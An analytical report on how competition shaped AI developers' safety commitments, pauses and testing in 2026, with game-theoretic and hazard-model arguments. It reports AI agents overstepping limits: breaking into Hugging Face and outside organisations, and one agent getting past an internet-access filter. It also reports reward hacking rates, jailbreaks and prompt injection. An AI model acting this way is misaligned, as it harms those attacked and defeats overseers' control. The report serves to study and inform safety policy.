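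Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work and submit its risk reports to outside reviewers.

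Anthropic cited competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* identifies the executive as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and reports the policy's argument that a pause by careful developers could leave the world less safe if others carried on.

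Anthropic also had reasons less related to rivals. It had hoped its policy would help people agree on how dangerous particular models were, but the answer remained unclear, especially for biological risks. It also pointed to the lack of agreement in Washington on regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thought the company had been wrong to make specific commitments and should set goals instead.

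The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that other people had relied on them. He wrote that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another and coordinate. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

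Gan's model supports Anthropic's claim that a developer pausing alone sacrifices a lot for limited safety, because in the model one developer's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would. But the pledge also helped rivals predict what Anthropic would do, and withdrawing it makes the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model harder to sustain.

OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models with dangerous capabilities, in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, criticises this clause along with Anthropic's change. It adds that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has retreated from its own. Axios'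 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

OpenAI might never use its clause. In theory, the clause could even discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival would know that others might follow. But it also carries a risk, which the strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's accompanying model illustrate. Two players who always copy each other's last move will stay Safe forever if both start Safe, and Unsafe forever if both start Unsafe. If only one starts Unsafe, they take turns playing Unsafe.

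The real industry did not start with every developer being safe. Four of the nine companies in the index had not published a safety framework. Depending on how a company interprets its conditions, it could easily find a competitor with weaker safeguards. The reviewers also object that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, which leaves the final judgement with the people responsible for the company's commercial success.

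### What companies disclose about safety spending

A developer could weaken its promises and still do more safety work than before. To tell whether it had, outsiders would need to know how many staff and how much computing power and time it devotes to making its systems safer. In a survey sent in April 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on their safety research teams. Five companies replied to the survey.

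Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, said how many people worked on safety. It reported "10+" people working on immediate product safety, such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). OpenAI listed eight areas of safety work, and Anthropic and Meta named several teams, but none of them gave staff numbers. The question did not cover computing power.

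Without these totals, nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of their effort goes to safety or whether that share has fallen. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects is one of the few public figures, but it doesn't include the size of the teams before or after. OpenAI was more forthcoming about money for outside work, telling the institute that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026, with resilience to AI risks as one of its main areas. That money may pay for useful research, but it is little guide to how OpenAI divides its own computing power between safety and new capabilities.

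In the survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before releasing a model was between two and three weeks. OpenAI said outsiders had finished testing only after its own staff were already using the model widely. Such testing can protect customers but comes too late to catch dangers inside the company, and the Hugging Face break-in later came mostly from an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release.

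One survey can't show whether testing periods became shorter as competition increased. To show that, companies would have to publish comparable figures for each new model and describe the testing, since evaluators may learn more in three weeks with an unrestricted model than in five with the public version. OpenAI gave some outside evaluators access to a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off some safety filters for its testers.

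### Independent grades

The July 2026 AI Safety Index rates companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades into a score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

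| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
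| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. It was already the weakest area in the previous edition, when companies received only Ds and Fs for it (Fortune, 2025). The reviewers credit the three leading companies with substantial research, but consider it far from a credible plan.

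Three companies clearly received lower overall grades than in December, while Meta improved. OpenAI's grade also appears to have fallen, but this is doubtful because the institute's own text lists a C+ for the same score. The lower grades at the bottom of the ranking don't necessarily mean that those companies reduced their safety work. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about it. They gave it an F for current harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

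The index has other weaknesses as a measure of safety work. The institute mostly has to accept what companies publish about themselves, and acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a grade partly reflects a company's position on policy. The evidence ends in early June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident or the pauses that followed.

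Companies further ahead in the race generally rank higher. This fits the idea that developers do less safety work when they fall behind, but the leaders also have more money for research and more dangerous capabilities to test. Chinese companies work under different laws, which may give them less reason to publish their own frameworks, although the institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation to reduce the resulting bias. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places.

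### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also give developers a reason to make their models safer. In December 2026, the safety start-up Gray Swan published tests of how AI models behave as agents, summarised in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In a set of 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8 percent of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete intensely with each other, took the top seven places.

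A plausible explanation is that customers notice reward hacking. Someone who pays for a working program doesn't want one that merely fools the tests. The same applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google did best at resisting these attacks. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon model only 2.3 percent of the time. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, hopes publishing such results will lead developers to compete on safety.

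Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A company that uses a model to write software gains little if the model also refuses to help design a pathogen. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened when testers kept trying to get around them.

Anthropic has nevertheless made progress on this kind of protection. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that would find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months before its deadline. The company compared an automated system with bounties run from April to September on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic set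 the goal and judged the result itself, but it finished a difficult piece of safety work early while racing other developers.

Some staff also seem to care about safety when they choose an employer, judging by Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruiting. Five of the nine companies in the index have published a safety framework and recently updated it. They did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so regulation may have influenced them more than customers or recruits did.

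Anthropic still held back after dropping its pledge. Nine months later, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of competition, a researcher would have to compare Anthropic with an Anthropic that had no rivals. Comparing the company in 2023 with the company in 2026 is a poor substitute, because over those years its models also became more dangerous, its revenue grew, governments passed new laws, and the company found some of its original thresholds hard to apply. Any of these changes could have affected how much safety work it did and what it was willing to promise.

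The documents come closest to showing a motive. Anthropic said that its rivals' behaviour was a reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI's rules take its rivals into account. These explanations are not conclusive, because a company might blame competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway, but they make it likely that competition weakened the promises. They don't establish that the companies did less safety work. The amount has probably grown at some of them, even if its share of their total effort has fallen.

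Comparing companies can't isolate the effect of competition either, because the companies are all in the same race. Anthropic and xAI face many of the same competitors but received very different grades, so differences such as wealth, leadership and company culture must matter too. The experiment could control for such differences, but it would need a group of players without rivals to measure the effect of competition. Even then, its results would be about individuals playing for small sums.

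Cases from other industries show that competition can lead a company to take deadly risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus. But people remember such cases because they ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often competitors behave this way, or how often a rival's better safety record makes a company more careful.

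Researchers could get better evidence, even without a company that has no rivals, if developers published how long they tested each model and how much staff and computing power they devoted to safety each quarter. When a competitor unexpectedly released a better model, researchers could then compare developers that were close to releasing a model with those that were not. If the developers close to release repeatedly cut their testing short after such surprises, competition would be hard to rule out as the cause. Embedded evaluators could collect these figures even if the companies refused to publish them.

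## Does it help when one developer slows down alone?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their own work, or held back a finished model, without any commitment from their rivals. In Gan's model, unilateral restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic claims that rivals also copy a careful company once they see that its precautions are workable and that people reward it for them. Gan's model leaves out this benefit.

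### What the companies stopped

Anthropic's longest delay was for Mythos, which it held back from February to June. When it announced the model in April, it called it too dangerous for the public, though an unauthorised group got access the same day, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. Amodei later wrote that the wait had probably cost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general release between April and June, but they have only Anthropic's word that it could have been released in February. A company can also keep using a model it withholds from customers, so a late release guards against misuse by customers more than against accidents inside the company.

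OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at releasing its latest models. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and an automatic scorer rewards its successes. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, but its existing products stayed on sale.

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause at the end of August. Its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company then paused some training. Anthropic had said earlier that it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.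 The pause lasted several weeks and applied to the riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises.

OpenAI had to stop again after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in new safeguards. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. Outsiders could see that the model had not been released, but only OpenAI could say which training runs had stopped and when they restarted. By December Gray Swan was already testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

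These training pauses were responses to failures. A company whose agents have just attacked someone has legal and commercial reasons to pause training, even if it doesn't care about catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January had no such trigger, according to Amodei. The company planned to wait at least six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and reviewed its training data. It also moved employees to safety work from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic could begin the January run with better methods and recover part of the lost time.

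Amodei's November essay describes two other limits. Anthropic delayed the general release of some new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the programs that spot dangerous requests. It also restricted its employees' use of one model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The restriction on employees addresses what a model might do inside the company, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

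Anthropic adopted a rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Work on alignment and security can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of research. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

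The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic only a little. Older models can continue the research during the wait, so the company loses only the new model's extra help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 about seven weeks later. If models that advance the frontier finished training at that rate, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research for two weeks in every seven. Tech Trenches points out that the essay names nobody to check the wait and promises no public log of which projects used the model.

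### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei's theory of how safeguards spread voluntarily also explains how one company's restraint could change what the others do. A company that adopts a precaution and stays competitive shows its rivals that the precaution is workable, and customers and journalists can add to the pressure from recruits. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He likens the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it. He argues that such a company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

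The spread of embedded evaluators seems to support him. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic has since brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

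But OpenAI might have done this without Anthropic's example. METR's investigators had already worked on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face break-in, and such a public failure gave the company its own reasons to invite outside scrutiny. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said that people at OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Altman's reply also came too quickly for recruits to have played the part that Amodei gives them.

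The safety practices that spread were also weaker than the companies had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic for dropping its pause pledge, welcomes the evaluators but says the companies have not given them the full access of an employee. He thinks the companies hold back because real access is expensive and inconvenient, and because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

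Anthropic's pause pledge is a counterexample. The company had more than two years to win rivals over by example, then gave up the pledge. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in its current scaling policy, since the total risk depends on several developers. Mowshowitz regarded this as the end of Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-government.

Evaluators may have spread while the pledge didn't because letting them in does less harm to a company's competitive position. The company gives up some secrecy and staff time, and its rivals can do the same without falling behind. A promise to stop is hardest to keep when a rival is close or ahead, because stopping then does the company the most harm. The delay of pretraining is more like the pledge, because it uses up part of Anthropic's lead, so rivals are less likely to copy it than they were to let in evaluators.

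Anthropic's example would be more persuasive if the company delayed and still kept its lead. It led the Artificial Analysis index in November, but with models it had already trained. Any loss from starting its next model late will show up only in 2027.

Amodei's evidence from recruits has a weakness too. Mowshowitz worries that people applying to Anthropic praise its precautions because they want to fit in. If they repeat the praise to the companies they turn down, those companies will overestimate how much recruits care about precautions. He still expects the effect to be good in most cases, because a rival may adopt a useful precaution for a mistaken reason.

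### Doubts about the delay

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the pretraining delay happened, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the new run start. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post on the delay asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and needed the computers for the later stages of their training, which would make the November gap part of the normal cycle.

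There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic stated in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before going public, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. A false statement there could expose the company to legal action, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Other commenters on StanislavKrym's post add that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that faking one would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain. The transfer of more than 100 technical staff is also harder to explain if only a date changed. But outsiders can't tell from this evidence how long the delay was, or how much capability work Anthropic gave up. An embedded evaluator who could read the company's planning documents could answer both questions.

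Another objection is that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, which the 14-day rule exempts. The line between safety work and other research is often unclear. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve its alignment and also make it a better assistant for AI researchers. Some exemption is necessary, because people can't study a new model for dangers without using it. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but until someone does, Anthropic is enforcing the rule on itself. Tech Trenches criticizes his experiment by quoting his own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

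Anthropic also decides when the delay ends, since it will start pretraining once it is satisfied with its progress. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that, even assuming Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry shouldn't police itself and Amodei is a poor choice to set the pace because his company is winning the race. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei would agree that the law should set the pace, and presents Anthropic's limits as first steps towards the legislation he proposes.

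Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it went public. These releases matter less if the main danger comes from training a much stronger model, because releasing an existing model doesn't create that danger. In Gan's model, though, deployed models carry their own danger, and releases also earn the money that pays for the next training run.

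### Does staying in front make the race faster?

Anthropic can set an example only while rivals pay attention to it, which requires staying near the front. Mowshowitz objects that the company is therefore running two races, one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes that a company doesn't have to be first to influence the others, though he says its influence is weaker when it is behind. That weakens the case for leading, since a company in second place could set much the same example while putting less pressure on its rivals.

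In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to argue that Anthropic could do harm by leaving the race. Suppose powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67 percent with Anthropic in the race and 60 percent without it.

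The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make other developers hurry. If competition with Anthropic lowered the chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 percentage points, no matter which developer came first, the world would be safer without the company. In Gan's scenario, a third racing developer raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. That figure can't be compared directly with RogerDearnaley's, because Gan starts from a much higher level of risk and treats all developers as equally careful. But the added risk from another competitor could plausibly be larger than the benefit of having a somewhat more careful one.

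RogerDearnaley's argument is about leaving the race, but a company can slow down temporarily without leaving. How long it can slow down depends on its lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and a developer three months ahead could delay that long only about twice before its closest rival caught up. CyberScoop interprets the essay as saying that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors pass it, and sees the delay as an attempt to get other companies to call for a larger halt.

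### How rivals and investors reacted

Google kept releasing models in the autumn. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google says Neon ranks first on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

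These releases provide little evidence about the effect of Anthropic's delay. Google must have started training the models long before Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, so the releases can't have been a response to it. A response would show up in Google's decisions about its next training runs, and Google doesn't publish those decisions. Nobody knows how fast Google would have moved if Anthropic had started pretraining in November.

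In a statement OpenAI published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to a delay like Anthropic's. OpenAI had already lost time to its safety problems that autumn, and RogerDearnaley thinks it lost about as much as Anthropic gave up. If so, Anthropic's delay set it back by less than six weeks relative to OpenAI.

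Elon Musk replied to the September essay with "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra fit that prediction, because both companies withheld the finished models. If developers mostly practise this kind of restraint, customers will get new capabilities later while the most advanced systems keep improving inside the companies.

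Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WSOC-TV. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't regard the delay as costly, but the rise is weak evidence for that. The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, before the shares began trading. The new information that day was the essay, which proposed legislation and set other limits on Anthropic's work. The index provider MSCI was also adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. The shares were up about 7 percent in the morning, and index buying may explain part of the later rise. The stock was also volatile, and Eadicicco reports that its total value had reached $2 trillion on its first day and then fallen to around $1.3 trillion.

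Even an accurate measure of how the share price responded would not show why Anthropic delayed. Investors might reward a sincere precaution because it makes a disaster or a stolen model less likely, or a publicity stunt because they expect it to bring in customers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people already saw Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy before the stock-market listing, while others saw it as a plan that went nowhere near far enough. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coinciding with product launches or fundraising, but admits this doesn't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic launched models and raised money so often that year that almost any warning would have come close to one or the other.

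Anthropic's motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do when it has more to lose by holding back. It chose this delay while it led the field and its main rival was having trouble of its own. If Anthropic extended the delay in January with a rival about to overtake it, that would be much better evidence that the company puts safety first.

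## How much would extra time reduce the risk?

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei hopes for much more time. He wrote in September that "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express). How much the risk would fall depends on how fast safety work progresses during the delay.

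### What people would do with the time

Amodei expects developers to use the time for alignment and interpretability research, longer testing, and operational excellence, his term for running training and security without avoidable mistakes. He also points out that laws take time to pass while AI advances quickly.

For some of this work, developers can tell when they have finished. Anthropic could count the security problems it fixed during its autumn delay, and it met its goal of automating the search for jailbreaks in about eight months. Nobody can tell when alignment research will be finished, because nobody knows how many discoveries are still missing. Work by institutions depends most on calendar time, because a company can assign more people or computers to a security problem but can't use them to make a legislature meet sooner.

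Amodei also warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the first serious harm could come before the one or two extra years he wants are over. That would be a reason to start with security and monitoring, which can help within months.

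### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and the calculation is a simplified version of Gan's hazard equation. Suppose all future AI development carries a cumulative hazard of 1.0. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−1.0), or 63 percent. Keeping today's models in use adds 0.01 to the hazard each month. Safety research cuts all later hazard at a rate of 8 percent a month.

If every developer pauses capability work for 12 months and continues safety research, the hazard of later development falls to e^(−0.08 × 12), or about 0.38. The models already in use add about 0.08 during the pause. This is less than 12 × 0.01 because the research makes them safer too. The total hazard is about 0.46, which corresponds to a 37 percent chance of catastrophe.

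If nobody learns anything during the year-long pause, the later hazard stays at 1.0 and the pause itself adds 0.12. The total hazard rises to 1.12, which corresponds to a 67 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Case | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1.00 | 63% |
| 12-month pause, no learning | 1.12 | 67% |
| 12-month pause, learning at 1% a month | 1.00 | 63% |
| 12-month pause, learning at 4% a month | 0.71 | 51% |
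| 12-month pause, learning at 8% a month | 0.46 | 37% |

A pause therefore helps only if people use the time for research that works. In this example, they must learn at a rate above 1 percent a month, or the danger from existing models outweighs what they learn.

The reduction in risk also depends on how long the pause lasts. If researchers learn at 8 percent a month, a six-week pause would lower the risk only from 63 to about 60 percent, and a two-year pause would lower it to 22 percent. These figures assume that everyone stops, researchers keep learning at the same rate, and what they learn from today's models also applies to later ones.

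### Where the learning rate comes from

Gan's own model uses a learning rate of 8.6 percent a month, close to the one in the example. He derived it from two estimates by the AI Futures Project, which he attributes to the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation from August 2026. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if developers go at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

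Gan describes both figures as judgements. He treated the government cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause, then calculated how fast people would have to learn for such a pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 8.6 percent is therefore a forecasting group's opinion converted into a monthly rate, and isn't based on any measurement of safety research.

Small changes in this rate make a large difference to the risk. If people learn a quarter more slowly, the risk falls from 86 percent at full speed to 60 percent with the pause. If they learn a quarter faster, it falls from 63 to 25 percent, and if they learn twice as fast, from 32 to 6 percent. The starting risk is as uncertain as the rate. If it were 25 percent at full speed, the same proportional cut in hazard would reduce it to 10 percent.

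### A ten-year delay

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes a world where the American and Chinese governments gain time by delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government follows the group's advice.

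Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks people would have too little time to get to know unfamiliar systems and couldn't follow their complicated work. *Plan A* would prohibit rapid bursts of progress driven by automated AI research, to keep capability growth closer to its historical pace. It would also require developers to publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including training methods and alignment techniques.

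In the worked example's terms, the plan is meant to add months and also to raise the learning rate, by letting researchers everywhere study every developer's methods. The example also suggests a reason to doubt that a whole decade is needed. With learning at 8 percent a month, a four-year pause would lower the risk to 13 percent, and a ten-year pause would lower it only to 12 percent, because almost all the remaining danger arises early in the pause. The case for ten years is stronger if safety research is slow, or if some of it has to wait for more capable models. *Plan A* would let capability advance during the decade, so researchers could study such models as they appeared.

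The plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence. A reader commenting on the announcement doubts that they will. Because the scenario takes political cooperation as given, it can show how a long delay might work but provides little evidence of how likely one is.

### What faster progress does to the value of a month

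On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the rate had risen 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that amounts to roughly two years of historical progress in one.

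METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees gave the estimates with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

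The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast by comparison. The public also has to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

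At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. With METR's range, it takes between four and nine. A six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a three-month delay did at the old pace. If safety researchers work no faster than before, at double the pace they get half as much done before models reach a given level of capability. But if AI speeds up alignment research just as much, developers may reach each level having done as much safety work as before. METR measured the pace of capability progress, so its estimate doesn't show whether safety research has sped up too.

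Faster progress can also make a late slowdown less useful. Gan compared two dangerous periods that each carry a 75 percent risk, one lasting 18 months at full speed and the other nine. When developers race, what people learn during one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 11 percentage points in both cases. But developers also spend longer using dangerous models, which adds back 2.6 points in the longer period and 6.4 in the shorter one. The month's net benefit therefore falls from about 8.3 points to 4.6. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from nine to 18 months, so the shorter case is realistic.

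Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests, from a simple extrapolation, that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view changed several times during the investigation. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a delay that takes a year to negotiate may not start before the most dangerous stage does.

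### Do researchers need the newest models?

Safety researchers may be unable to solve a future system's problems until they can examine it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes this idea in a model of when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level ability. He argues that before AGI exists, researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms will matter. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work.

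Bostrom assumes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, and fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years before becoming very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

Amodei answers that current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The July break-in supports him. METR's investigators had only six days to examine what OpenAI's agents had written and done, and people could spend months studying that incident without training anything new. The findings might not apply to a model trained by a different method, so his answer is a stronger argument for a delay of a year or two than for a permanent halt at today's level.

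Gan and Bostrom disagree about when a pause does the most good. In Gan's model, people learn the same amount from a month of safety research however capable the models are. An early pause is then better, because the models in use are less dangerous and the knowledge reduces the risk from then on. Bostrom would save the pause for the end, when he expects people to learn fastest.

Bostrom's plan has a practical weakness, because developers would have to pause when they were close to winning, which is when Tan's model suggests they would be most tempted to rush. Bostrom thinks company leaders or policymakers might still have more control over such a pause than over when AGI arrives, since intense competition largely determines that date.

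### Computing power that piles up

Companies can keep building data centres during a pause. When it ends, they have more computing power than when it began, and progress jumps.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. After a 12-month pause, developers would have four times as much computing power and would work twice as fast. By his formulas, the remaining 18 months of development would then take about 11, so the pause would delay completion by only about five months. The 40 percent figure that Gan used to set his learning rate assumes that computing power doesn't grow during the pause.

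The danger is greater if an agreement to slow down collapses. *plan a by ai 2040*, a discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong, compares the stored computing power to dry tinder. Suppose that without a slowdown, a shortage of computing power would have prevented AI from improving itself explosively, and the risk of extinction would have been 10 percent. A failed slowdown could then cause that explosive improvement.

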